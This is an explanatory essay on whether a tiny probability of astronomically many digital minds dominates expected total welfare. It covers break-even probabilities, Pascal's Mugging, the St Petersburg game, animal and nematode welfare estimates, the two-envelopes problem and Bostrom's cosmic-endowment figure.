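# Expected moral value when there is a tiny chance of astronomically many digital minds

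## The question and the basic sum

A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, so it can fare well or badly. Suppose a large population of biological organisms certainly exists, and there is a very small chance that an astronomically large population of digital minds will exist alongside it. How much total welfare should one expect the two populations to contain? Does the answer change if one ignores possibilities with tiny probabilities?

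Given a few assumptions, calculating the expected total value takes only multiplication and addition. If the possible number of digital minds is large enough, they account for nearly all of that total, even if the chance that they will exist is one in a trillion. Deciding whether to ignore such a small chance is much harder. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed doing so in 1714, and philosophers still disagree about it.

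Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was 90% that digital minds are possible in principle. The group put the chance that someone will eventually create them at 73%. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds likely or important. Both figures concern the existence of any digital minds. The tiny probability in this problem is the chance of astronomically many, which could be far lower.

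Digital minds could reach such numbers because software is easy to copy. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that a digital population could grow as fast as people can build hardware for it, so growth that would take a human population centuries could happen in a fraction of one human lifetime. Each mind would probably cost less to sustain than a human body. It might also run thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a brain, and so live through many subjective years in one calendar year.

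### Welfare and expected value

Welfare is how well or badly a being's life goes for that being. The unit here is the human-life-equivalent, the amount of welfare in one ordinary human life. A fly whose whole life held a millionth as much would score 0.000001, and a life with more bad than good would score below zero. Putting flies, people and software on a single scale is a large step, and it causes much of the practical difficulty.

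A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. To get the expected value of a prospect, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. A rescue attempt with a 30% chance of saving 100 people, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 30 lives saved. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives the general rule in terms of utility, a number for how good an outcome is:

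EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Here X is the prospect, o ranges over its possible outcomes, p(o) is the probability of an outcome, and u(o) is its utility. If we replace u(o) with the outcome's total welfare, the formula gives expected total welfare.

The rescue will never save exactly 30 people, so using 30 to judge it needs a defence. One standard defence is that over many such attempts, the average number saved per attempt will very probably be close to 30. Kosonen objects that this depends on which gambles actually come up, and the defence looks weak for digital minds. A one-in-a-trillion event needs roughly a trillion trials before it is likely to happen even once, and history runs only once. The other standard defence derives the rule from axioms about rational preference. But those axioms support maximizing expected utility, and they don't require utility to rise in proportion to welfare.

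### What the sum assumes

Adding up expected welfare across both populations assumes that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it. Two lives at one unit each are then worth as much as one life at two units, and enough lives with little welfare outweigh a few lives with a lot. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, calls this view totalism and uses it throughout. Many philosophers reject it. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, applies it to ants and humans. If a huge population of ants would have more total pleasure than a small population of humans, the ant population is better under totalism, however little pleasure each ant has. Sebo would rather accept that result than give up the theory behind it, but grants that others may choose differently.

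The sum also counts equal welfare equally, whatever the being is made of. *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (Bostrom 2001) states that "substrate is morally irrelevant", provided that the difference between silicon and tissue doesn't affect functioning or consciousness. Wilkinson makes the same assumption about lives run on computers, and adds that his argument needs only a possibility that it is true. That seems right, because a person who doubts that digital lives matter as much as biological ones can lower the probability or the welfare per mind, and with a large enough population the digital side may still have the higher expected value.

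The sum also assumes risk neutrality, so it ranks a sure 1,000 units of welfare equally with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million units, although many people would take the sure thing. Wilkinson distinguishes expected value, which works this way, from expected utility, which first converts value into utility using an increasing function. That function can flatten out as value grows, or approach a ceiling. Someone who uses such a function can agree about every probability and population size and still reach a different ranking.

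The sum can be useful even to people who don't accept these assumptions as a complete moral theory. Sebo adopts classical utilitarianism, which includes totalism, for simplicity, but recommends a more pluralistic theory for most people in practice.

### The formula and the break-even probability

Let M be the number of biological organisms and b the expected welfare of each. Let N be the number of digital minds if the large digital population comes about, d the welfare of each, and p the probability that it does come about. There are then two possible outcomes. With probability 1 − p only the organisms exist, and total welfare is Mb. With probability p both populations exist, and total welfare is Mb + Nd. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

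E = (1 − p) × Mb + p × (Mb + Nd) = Mb + pNd

Mb is the biological term and pNd is the digital term. The biological term isn't multiplied by a probability because the organisms exist whether or not the digital minds do. If the digital minds replaced the organisms, the biological term would shrink to (1 − p)Mb, which is almost equal to Mb when p is tiny.

The p in the formula can stand for more than one kind of doubt. Sebo compares beings who would certainly be sentient but will probably never exist with beings who certainly exist but are probably not sentient, such as microbes. The arithmetic is identical. A vast number of computers that will certainly exist, and that have a very small chance of being minds at all, would therefore enter the sum in the same way as a vast number of undoubted minds that will probably never exist. (This treats their sentience as all or nothing across the whole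 population.)

The break-even probability, p*, is the probability at which the two terms are equal. Setting pNd equal to Mb and dividing both sides by Nd gives

p* = Mb / (Nd)

The digital term is larger whenever p is above p*. Because p* does not depend on p, two people who disagree widely about the chance of a huge digital population can still agree about which term dominates, as long as both are sure that the chance is above p* or both are sure that it is below. If digital lives would be bad, d is negative, and p* is calculated from the absolute value of d.

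Both terms must cover the same stretch of time. The most readily available figure for organisms counts only those alive now, while the figure for digital minds tends to include all those who might ever live. Comparing these figures understates the biological side, because biological life has a long future too. Sebo cites an estimate that the Earth will probably stay habitable for at least another billion years.

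### A worked example

The numbers in this example are round figures chosen to show how the sum behaves, not estimates of real-world values.

Suppose that M = 10²⁰ organisms (a hundred billion billion) live during some period, with welfare b = 10⁻⁶ each, a millionth of a human life. Suppose that the digital population, if it comes about in the same period, contains N = 10³⁰ minds whose lives go as well as ordinary human lives, so that d = 1. Let the probability of this be p = 10⁻¹², one in a trillion. Then:

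- the biological term is 10²⁰ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁴ human-life-equivalents
- the digital term is 10⁻¹² × 10³⁰ × 1 = 10¹⁸ human-life-equivalents
- the expected total is 1.0001 × 10¹⁸
- the break-even probability is 10¹⁴ / 10³⁰ = 10⁻¹⁶

The digital term is 10,000 times the biological term. One in a trillion is roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads forty times in a row. The digital term would remain larger until the chance fell to that of about fifty-three heads in a row.

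Other work has considered figures similar to the millionth of a human life assigned to each organism here. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) consider the claim that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience. They note that, if so, the interests of the roughly 10¹⁹ living insects would vastly outweigh those of humanity. They call the claim scientifically "not unreasonable" and leave open whether to accept the conclusion or reject the ethical principle that leads to it.

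The table shows what happens when N or p changes by a factor of 1,000.

| Change to the example | Digital term | Digital term ÷ biological term | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁸ | 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| N 1,000 times larger | 10²¹ | 10 million | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| N 1,000 times smaller | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10⁻¹³ |
| p 1,000 times larger | 10²¹ | 10 million | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| p 1,000 times smaller | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
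| N and p both 1,000 times smaller | 10¹² | 0.01 | 10⁻¹³ |

The digital term is still larger if either N or p is 1,000 times too high, but if both are, the biological term is larger by a factor of 100. Guesses about the far future can easily be wrong by more than a factor of 1,000. If N is 1,000 times larger and p is 1,000 times smaller, the two changes cancel and the digital term stays the same.

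Counting the two populations over different periods can also reverse the result. Suppose the 10²⁰ organisms were only those alive at one moment, a new set replaced them every year for a billion years, and the 10³⁰ digital minds were spread over the whole billion years. The correct M would then be 10²⁹, and the biological term would be 10²³, which is 100,000 times the digital term. The example stipulates a shared period to avoid this error.

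If the digital lives are bad, with d = −1, the digital term becomes −10¹⁸ and the expected total is about −9.999 × 10¹⁷. The certain welfare of every organism offsets only about 0.01% of the digital term. This case deserves as much attention as the positive one. The respondents in Caviola and Saad's survey reached no consensus on whether digital welfare will be positive or negative on balance, though they leaned slightly towards positive. Those who expected it to be negative pointed to designers who neglect welfare, to mistreatment and to suffering during training. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions in this area, also cites a warning that digital suffering could quickly become much greater than other suffering.

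Even when it is uncertain whether digital lives would be good or bad, the digital term outweighs the biological one unless the two possibilities are almost equally likely. If good lives (d = 1) and bad lives (d = −1) are exactly equally likely, the expected value of d is zero and so is the digital term. At 51% to 49%, the expected value of d is 0.02 and the digital term is 2 × 10¹⁶, still 200 times the biological one. The biological term outweighs the digital one only if the probability of good lives is within 0.005 percentage points of 50%.

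### Why the result looks suspicious

In the example, total welfare will almost certainly be 10¹⁴, but there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that it will be about 10³⁰. The expected total of 10¹⁸ matches neither outcome, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely one.

However small p is, the digital term is larger if N is greater than Mb/(pd), provided p is above zero and d is positive. If p is one in 10¹⁰⁰, for example, a population of more than 10¹¹⁴ is enough. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the general view behind this, which is that any sure good, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance.

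Wilkinson's illustration, Dyson's Wager, also involves minds on computers. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first would certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The second researches computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has a tiny chance of making it possible to run infinitely many blissful lives on computers. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive but still defends fanaticism, arguing that the alternatives are worse.

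The best-known case against such reasoning is Pascal's Mugging, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. In Bostrom's version (*Pascal's mugging*, 2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a magical reward the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has the power and will keep the promise at one in 10 quadrillion, and he values the wallet at one happy day. The mugger therefore offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which at those odds gives an expected value of 100 happy days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

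Pascal has already told the mugger that his utility has no upper limit, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he does not believe in risk aversion. These are close to the assumptions of the basic sum. His probability of one in 10 quadrillion also happens to equal the break-even probability in the worked example. The main difference is that the mugger hears Pascal's probability first and then names a reward large enough to outweigh it. Nobody can choose the number of digital minds that way, so a person who cites a very large N should explain where it comes from.

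Magic and bad faith may not explain the whole problem, though. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue, the mugger drops the Seventh Dimension and cites published estimates instead. The Earth should stay habitable for around a billion years. With an average of a billion people alive at a time, about ten quadrillion people could yet live. Pascal checks the sources and finds them reasonable.

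The puzzle is much older than either dialogue. In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli sent the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort some problems about a game with a die. His letters appear in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (translated 2013). A player throws until a six comes up. If the prize is one coin for a six on the first throw, two for a six on the second, three on the third and so on, the game is worth 6 coins on average. If the prize instead doubles with each throw, the expectation is infinite, because each extra throw multiplies the probability by 5/6 and the prize by 2, so each possible outcome adds more to the sum than the one before.

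Gabriel Cramer simplified the game in 1728 by using a coin, and this version became known as the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, 8 on the fourth. The expected prize is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

which grows without end. Yet no sensible person, Cramer remarked, would pay even 20 coins to play.

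Bernoulli suggested a solution in a letter of February 1714. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they contribute a great deal to the expectation. Modern discounting rules, which treat probabilities below some threshold as zero, descend from this idea. As Kosonen points out, "discounting" here does not refer to discounting the future.

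Cramer preferred to adjust the value of the prizes. He said that money beyond about 16.8 million coins (2²⁴) would give him no more pleasure, and with that ceiling the game is worth 13 coins. Bernoulli objected that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they regard the loss as practically certain, not because of how much they would enjoy a hundred million. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010) reports an experiment that varied the maximum length of the game. The results fit the conjecture that people neglect very improbable events, which gives some support to Bernoulli's explanation of their behavior, but they don't show whether people are right to neglect such events.

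Bernoulli himself saw that the weak point of the proposal was deciding when a probability is small enough to ignore. Writing to Cramer in 1728, he tried to infer the limit from people's behaviour. If sensible people treat winning 20 coins or more as impossible, they ignore a probability of 1/32, and the game is worth 2 coins. In 1732 he redid the sum with one more prize included and got 2½. But he did not believe that anyone could fix the limit exactly, since there is no good reason to ignore a probability of 1/100 while keeping one of 1/99. Cramer thought this favoured his own method, because he could ask himself how much wealth would be enough for him but could never say at what point a probability becomes zero.

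In the worked example, suppose we ignore any outcome less likely than the threshold. A threshold above one in a trillion removes the digital minds and reduces the expected total from about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁴, while a lower threshold leaves the total unchanged.

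## The biological side: numbers of organisms and welfare per organism

The worked example assumed 10²⁰ organisms, each with a millionth of the welfare in a human life. Real counts suggest that the number of organisms is about right. The welfare figure could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and for most wild animals nobody knows whether it is positive.

### How many organisms there are

The United Nations estimated that 8.09 billion humans were alive in 2023, and the Food and Agriculture Organization recorded 1.58 billion cattle and 27.2 billion chickens that year. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* (Grilo, 2025) collects these figures along with less certain ones for other groups alive at any one time: roughly 223 billion farmed fish, 230 billion farmed shrimp, 50 billion wild birds, 100 billion to a trillion wild mammals, and 10¹⁵ wild fish.

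Arthropods (insects, spiders, mites, crustaceans and their relatives) are far more numerous. In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) combined about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. They estimate that soil holds about 10¹⁹ arthropods, give or take a factor of two, and that those above ground add little to the total. About 95% of the soil arthropods are mites and springtails, which aren't insects. Soil ants number about 5 × 10¹⁶ (range 1 × 10¹⁶ to 9 × 10¹⁶) and termites about 10¹⁷.

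Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use a figure of 10¹⁹ living insects, which is probably at least 20 times too high. Their argument still holds after the correction, because 5 × 10¹⁷ insects, each with a millionth of human capacity, would outweigh humanity by about 60 to 1.

Nematodes, which are mostly microscopic roundworms, are the most abundant animals on Earth. *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther) puts the number in surface soils at 4.4 × 10²⁰. Grilo raises this to 4.89 × 10²⁰ to allow for deeper soil. *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2020) compiles 6,825 samples, in which the median density ranges from 44 nematodes per 100 grams of dry soil in hot deserts to 2,695 in tundra. *Developing a database and analysis pipeline for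 soil nematode abundance* (Braley and Wang, 2024) notes that the global database lacks a lot of tropical data.

Bacteria and archaea, both single-celled, outnumber all animals. There are about 10³⁰ of them, which is also the number of digital minds in the worked example.

### Which organisms might be sentient

An organism has welfare only if it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls a being a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient, one that would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. His candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and all adult insects. He lists nematodes, spiders and insect larvae only as priorities for investigation,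 and considers the case for plants and bacteria speculative.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that anyone can draw these lines so firmly. Birch includes adult insects because they have a brain region called the central complex, but many leading theories tie consciousness to connections within a brain rather than to any one region. Some of the animals awaiting investigation might be just as sentient as the candidates but less studied.

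Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares welfare across species, gives rough lower limits for the probability that an animal is sentient. It sees no good argument for going below 30% for adult pigs, chickens, carp and salmon, or below 1% for the invertebrates it studied, which include shrimp, bees and silkworms.

It did not study nematodes. The best-known species, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons. Grilo gives nematodes at least a 10% chance of sentience, quoting the philosopher Kristin Andrews on experiments in which the worms form long-term memories and learn by association. Morphine changes how quickly they respond to heat. Hungry worms will also cross a noxious area to reach food, although Birch and colleagues suspect that one reflex is just inhibiting another. A reader of Grilo's post replied that if such a small network could have welfare, people would have found digital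 consciousness by now. This follows only if we would have recognised it, which is doubtful, though 302 neurons is very few.

### How researchers compare welfare across species

Between 2021 and 2022, Rethink Priorities estimated "welfare ranges" for 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can be in at a given time, with the human range set at 1. Nobody can measure the intensity of a shrimp's pain directly, so the researchers started from what pleasure and pain probably do for an animal, such as helping it learn and choose. They listed over 100 traits that might indicate these abilities, searched the scientific literature for evidence of each one in each species, and combined the results in several models. Finally, they adjusted for how fast each species may experience time and for the chance that it isn't sentient.

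| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The uncertainty ranges are so wide that the order of the species means little. The researchers find it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but they had no principled way to correct the result, so they left it unchanged. They call all the numbers placeholders.

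Estimates of welfare per organism depend heavily on two philosophical assumptions. One is hedonism, the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. The other is that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Rethink Priorities argues that rejecting hedonism might cut its animal estimates by about two thirds, but not by much more, because pleasure and pain matter a lot on most other theories too.

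A welfare range also doesn't measure how long or how well an animal lives. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for ten years has one sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80 years, whether its life is good or miserable.

Bob Fischer, who led the project, has since published a book on the subject, and Grilo reports that Rethink Priorities now stands behind the book's estimates. Grilo finds that they can be approximated fairly well by dividing an animal's number of neurons by the human number, 86 billion, and raising the result to the power 0.188. This formula explains about 79% of the variation in the estimates. Under it, an animal needs 209,000 times as many neurons as another to have ten times the welfare range. Grilo's own best guess is an exponent of 0.5, which gives small animals much less welfare.

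There is good reason to distrust both versions. A report for the original project found no straightforward evidence that neuron counts reliably predict the capacities relevant to welfare. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) calls the project the most comprehensive attempt so far at comparing species but thinks many people in effective altruism trust its numbers too much.

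### Adding up the biological term

Lifespans vary so much between species that it is easier to add up welfare per year than per life. In the table below, one unit is the welfare of a fully happy human over one year. Each group's contribution is the number of organisms in it, times the chance that they are sentient, times the welfare each has per year if they are.

The numbers of animals come from Grilo. For the chance of sentience, the table extends Rethink Priorities' lower limits to every group, using 30% for all vertebrates other than humans and 1% for all invertebrates. To get welfare per year, the table multiplies the range from the square-root rule by Grilo's estimate of how well the animals live, where 1 is fully happy and 0 is neutral. Grilo's ranges already allow for the possibility that an animal isn't sentient, so multiplying by a separate chance of sentience gives that possibility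 more weight in this total than in Grilo's.

| Group | Number alive | Chance of sentience | Welfare per year if sentient | Contribution per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.09 × 10⁹ | 1 | 0.885 | 7.2 × 10⁹ |
| Cattle | 1.58 × 10⁹ | 0.3 | 0.062 | 2.9 × 10⁷ |
| Chickens | 2.72 × 10¹⁰ | 0.3 | −0.106 | −8.7 × 10⁸ |
| Farmed fish | 2.23 × 10¹¹ | 0.3 | −0.058 | −3.9 × 10⁹ |
| Farmed shrimp | 2.30 × 10¹¹ | 0.01 | −0.0088 | −2.0 × 10⁷ |
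| Wild mammals and birds | 3.66 × 10¹¹ | 0.3 | 0.017 | 1.9 × 10⁹ |
| Wild fish | 10¹⁵ | 0.3 | −0.0027 | −8.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Soil ants and termites | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.01 | −3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | −4.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Soil springtails and mites | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.01 | −5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.9 × 10¹² |
| Soil nematodes | 4.89 × 10²⁰ | 0.01 | −1.32 × 10⁻⁵ | −6.5 × 10¹³ |
| Total | | | | −7.1 × 10¹³ |

An 80-year human life at 0.885 units a year amounts to about 71 units, so the total is roughly −10¹² human-life-equivalents per year, or −10¹⁴ over a century. By coincidence, the biological term in the worked example has the same magnitude but the opposite sign.

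The table leaves out pigs, sheep and all marine invertebrates, although Rosenberg and colleagues note that marine arthropods have about ten times the biomass of those on land. It also leaves out microbes, because a rule based on neurons assigns them zero welfare.

### How nematodes can decide the size and the sign

Nematodes account for 91% of the total, but their probability of sentience is disputed. If it were zero, the total would shrink to −6.2 × 10¹². At Grilo's 10%, it would grow to −6.5 × 10¹⁴, about 100 times as large.

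The neuron exponent matters even more. Here is the yearly welfare of all soil nematodes for different exponents, using Grilo's method without the extra 1% discount.

| Exponent | Welfare range of a nematode | All soil nematodes, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.024 | −2.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.5 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | −6.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ | −3.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −950 |

Humans contribute 7.2 × 10⁹ in every row. An exponent of 2 makes nematodes irrelevant, while an exponent of 0.19 makes them 400 million times as important as humanity. *Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* (Grilo, 2025) gave an earlier estimate of 6.68 × 10⁻⁶ for a nematode's welfare range, which is between the values for exponents of 0.5 and 1.

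This reverses the result of the worked example. With an exponent of 0.19, a century of nematode lives comes to about −4 × 10¹⁸ human-life-equivalents, four times the size of the digital term. So someone who extends Rethink Priorities' current figures to nematodes could accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10³⁰ digital minds and still find the biological side larger. But the extension seems doubtful, since it gives a worm with 302 neurons about a fortieth of a human's welfare range. According to *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, Fischer thinks the method behind the original estimates doesn't apply to silkworms or anything as simple.

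The same post argues that, on Rethink Priorities' assumptions, microbes would matter much more than nematodes. With 10³⁰ microbes, an expected welfare of only 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ units each would match the total in the table. If the chance that microbes are sentient were one in a billion, a sentient microbe would need less than a ten-millionth of the welfare of a happy human to reach that expected value.

The evidence that wild fish and soil animals have negative welfare is also weak. Grilo's figures of −0.25 for these animals and positive one third for wild mammals and birds are both guesses. The usual argument that small wild animals have bad lives is that many species produce huge numbers of offspring, most of which die young, so there may be too few pleasant lives to make up for the painful deaths. The argument depends on how much a newly hatched animal can feel and how long it takes to die. A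 2018 estimate by Karolina Sarek, Joey Savoie and David Moss put the typical wild bug at −0.42, which is worse than Grilo's guess. Grilo remains very uncertain and recommends research into whether nematode lives are good or bad.

If the true figure were +0.25, the total would be about +7.1 × 10¹³. Someone who gave a 60% chance to −0.25 and a 40% chance to +0.25 would expect a total of about −1.4 × 10¹³, still some 2,000 times the size of the human contribution. The sign matters when choosing whether to increase or reduce these populations, but the break-even probability depends only on the size of the biological term. A tenfold change in that term changes the probability tenfold.

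### The two-envelopes problem

People who agree on the probabilities can still average over uncertainty about an animal's welfare in different ways. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is equally likely to be the same as a human's or a hundredth of it.

Averaging the chicken-to-human ratio gives (1 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.505, so a chicken counts for about half a human. Averaging the human-to-chicken ratio gives (1 + 100) / 2 = 50.5, so a chicken counts for about a fiftieth of a human. If we can relieve equally severe suffering, relative to what each can feel, in either one human or ten chickens, then helping the chickens has the higher expected value in human units, by 5.05 to 1, but helping the human has the higher expected value in chicken units, by 50.5 to 10.

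The name comes from a puzzle about two sealed envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. Whichever you pick, the other seems to hold either double or half as much, so it seems to be worth 25% more on average. After swapping, you could use the same reasoning to justify swapping back. The mistake is to treat the amount in your own envelope as fixed while you consider both possibilities.

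Comparing chickens with humans raises a similar problem. In human units, a human's welfare is fixed and a chicken's varies across hypotheses, while chicken units do the reverse. The hypotheses state only the ratio between the two, so they don't settle which unit is right. Unless the hypotheses agree on that ratio, averaging in human units always gives the animal more weight than averaging in animal units. Rethink Priorities and Grilo both use human units, setting the human value at 1.

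There is a decent case for holding the amount of human welfare fixed and measuring animal welfare against it. We know human pleasure and pain from the inside, so it seems natural to treat how much a chicken feels in comparison as the uncertain quantity. Using an animal's welfare as the unit also fails if the animal might have no welfare, because the ratio of human to animal welfare would then be infinite. But some hypotheses are about what makes any experience intense. If intensity depends on the number of neurons, for example, then perhaps human pain involves more suffering than we would otherwise have thought, and we shouldn't hold the human amount fixed. If the hypotheses are rival moral theories, they may not share a unit at all.

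The problem gets worse for digital minds because the plausible ratios are further apart. Suppose that a digital life contains either a million times the welfare of a human life or a millionth of it, with equal probability. In human units the average is about 500,000, so the digital term in the worked example rises from 10¹⁸ to 5 × 10²³, while the biological term is 10¹⁴. In digital units, each human life is worth about 500,000 digital lives on average. The biological term is then 5 × 10¹⁹ and the digital term is 10¹⁸, so the biological side is 50 times larger. The two calculations use the same hypotheses and probabilities and differ only in the choice of unit.

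So anyone who estimates d, the welfare per digital mind, should state what they are holding fixed. Human units seem the better default for factual questions about a particular system, but using them only partly solves the problem.

### Many small minds against fewer large ones

If ants would have more pleasure in total than humans, totalism favours the ants, other things being equal. Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion".

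The name is a play on Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, which concerns only humans. Suppose a million people have a million units of pleasure each. Doubling the population and taking one unit from each person nearly doubles the total. After enough repetitions, everyone has a single unit, yet the total has never fallen. Many people find the first step attractive and the final population terrible. The version with ants doesn't require imagining drab human lives, because vast populations of small minds already exist in nature.

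Sebo distrusts the intuition against favouring the ants, because self-interest, bias towards our own species and insensitivity to large numbers would produce it even if it were wrong. But Sebo thinks that in practice, even if we accept the rebugnant conclusion, we will rarely have reason to favour insects in the near future, because we know how to improve human lives but not how to give insects good ones. If humanity survives, it may also do more for small minds in the long run than insects would if left to themselves.

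Sebo then says that an astronomically large population with an astronomically low chance of sentience, such as microbes, is a harder case than beings with a 10% chance. Sebo calls the resulting problem "Pascal's bugging", after Pascal's Mugging. If the population is large enough, expected value favours it even if each member would feel almost nothing.

One could avoid this conclusion by assigning a probability of exactly zero to microbes having experiences. Sebo thinks this would be rash, because each of us has direct access to only one mind and some theories of consciousness imply that microbes have experiences. He finds it more plausible that their expected welfare is too low to matter despite their numbers. Another option is to ignore probabilities below some very low threshold, but then one must decide whether the threshold applies to each microbe or to microbes as a group.

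Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, considers blissful insects borrowed from a novel. He assumes a 0.1% chance that the insects are sentient, and that each one, if sentient, has a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. The resources that sustain one human could produce 100 million of them a day for 100,000 days. The expected total is 0.001 × 10⁸ × 10⁵ × 10⁻⁶ = 10,000 human lifetimes of pleasure (Schwitzgebel's post mistakenly gives a thousand). He suggests that readers who think this is the wrong conclusion should consider whether classical utilitarianism is mistaken.

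Rejecting utilitarianism may not avoid the question of how to treat large populations of small beings. Sebo points out that this question arises for any theory with a duty to help others or to avoid harming them. Someone who holds such a theory could deny that human and ant welfare are comparable, or that the world with the most total pleasure is best.

### What this implies for human priority

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong examine what such principles, if right, would mean for humanity's place. They review Birch's book, Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025) and the anthropologist Webb Keane's *Animals, Robots, Gods* (2025). They argue that all three books come close to a radical conclusion but stop short of it.

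Birch wants panels of citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask what a panel would look like if it represented each species by its population, its likelihood of sentience and its degree of sentience. Assuming a 10% chance that insects have a millionth of human sentience, they calculate that insects would get about a hundred representatives for every one that humans get. With the lower insect count above, insects would get about six. An ordinary panel would never agree to raze London to prevent the insect deaths there, but the reviewers can't find anything in Birch's principles that explains why it should refuse.

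Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise a similar objection to Sebo. In his book, Sebo takes seriously the possibilities that insects matter morally, that all beings who matter have an equal stake in life, and that the value of their lives adds up. If all three were true, we would have to steer a runaway trolley away from two ants and towards a human stranger. Yet Sebo recommends only modest sacrifices for nonhumans while we still meet our own needs. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect this is partly because he anticipates how readers would react to anything stronger. They imagine humans living modestly as maintenance workers on a planet covered in servers that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AIs, and judge this consistent with Sebo's framework. The expected number of blissful minds would be a trillion, more than a hundred times the human population.

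They also object to the titles of two of Sebo's chapters, which suggest that we should assume a being matters if it might. They say a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming that the harm will happen. The worked example uses the same probability, but their objection doesn't apply to the expected-value calculation, which multiplies the harm by one trillionth instead of treating it as certain.

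It is also hard to defend human priority by appealing to our reasoning, emotional depth or relationships. If those put us above insects, a future AI with more of them might rank above us by the same argument. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously convenient to suppose that humans are just above the only threshold that matters.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that if certain common ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves much less priority than it gets. Their September 2025 draft took no stand on whether to accept that result or reject the principles. By the time the journal *Ethics* published the review in April 2026, they had disclosed a disagreement. One is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, and the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that implies this.

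## The digital side: how many minds there could be and how probable they are

Estimates of the future digital population range from about five million minds in 2030 to 10⁵⁸ lives over the whole future. The largest figures describe what physics would permit, and the smallest describe what people might build in the next few years. Neither gives the probability that an astronomically large population will exist, and there is much less evidence about that probability.

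### Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives

The best-known large figure comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He estimates how many computations a civilisation could perform with every star it could reach, then divides by the number needed to run one human life. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an online post, reprints the passage. The steps are:

1. Self-copying probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10²⁰ stars. The accelerating expansion of the universe puts the rest out of range.
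2. Solar collectors surrounding a star like the Sun would capture about 10²⁶ watts. Bradbury (1999), in *Matrioshka Brains*, gives the same figure.
3. Computers close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, could use that power to perform about 10⁴⁷ operations per second.
4. Across 10²⁰ stars, that makes 10⁶⁷ operations per second.
5. A typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, or 30 billion years, so the total is 10⁸⁵ operations.
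6. A whole brain emulation, which is a working software copy of a human brain, needs about 10¹⁸ operations per second. A hundred subjective years last about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so one life takes roughly 10²⁷ operations.
7. Dividing 10⁸⁵ by 10²⁷ gives 10⁵⁸ lives.

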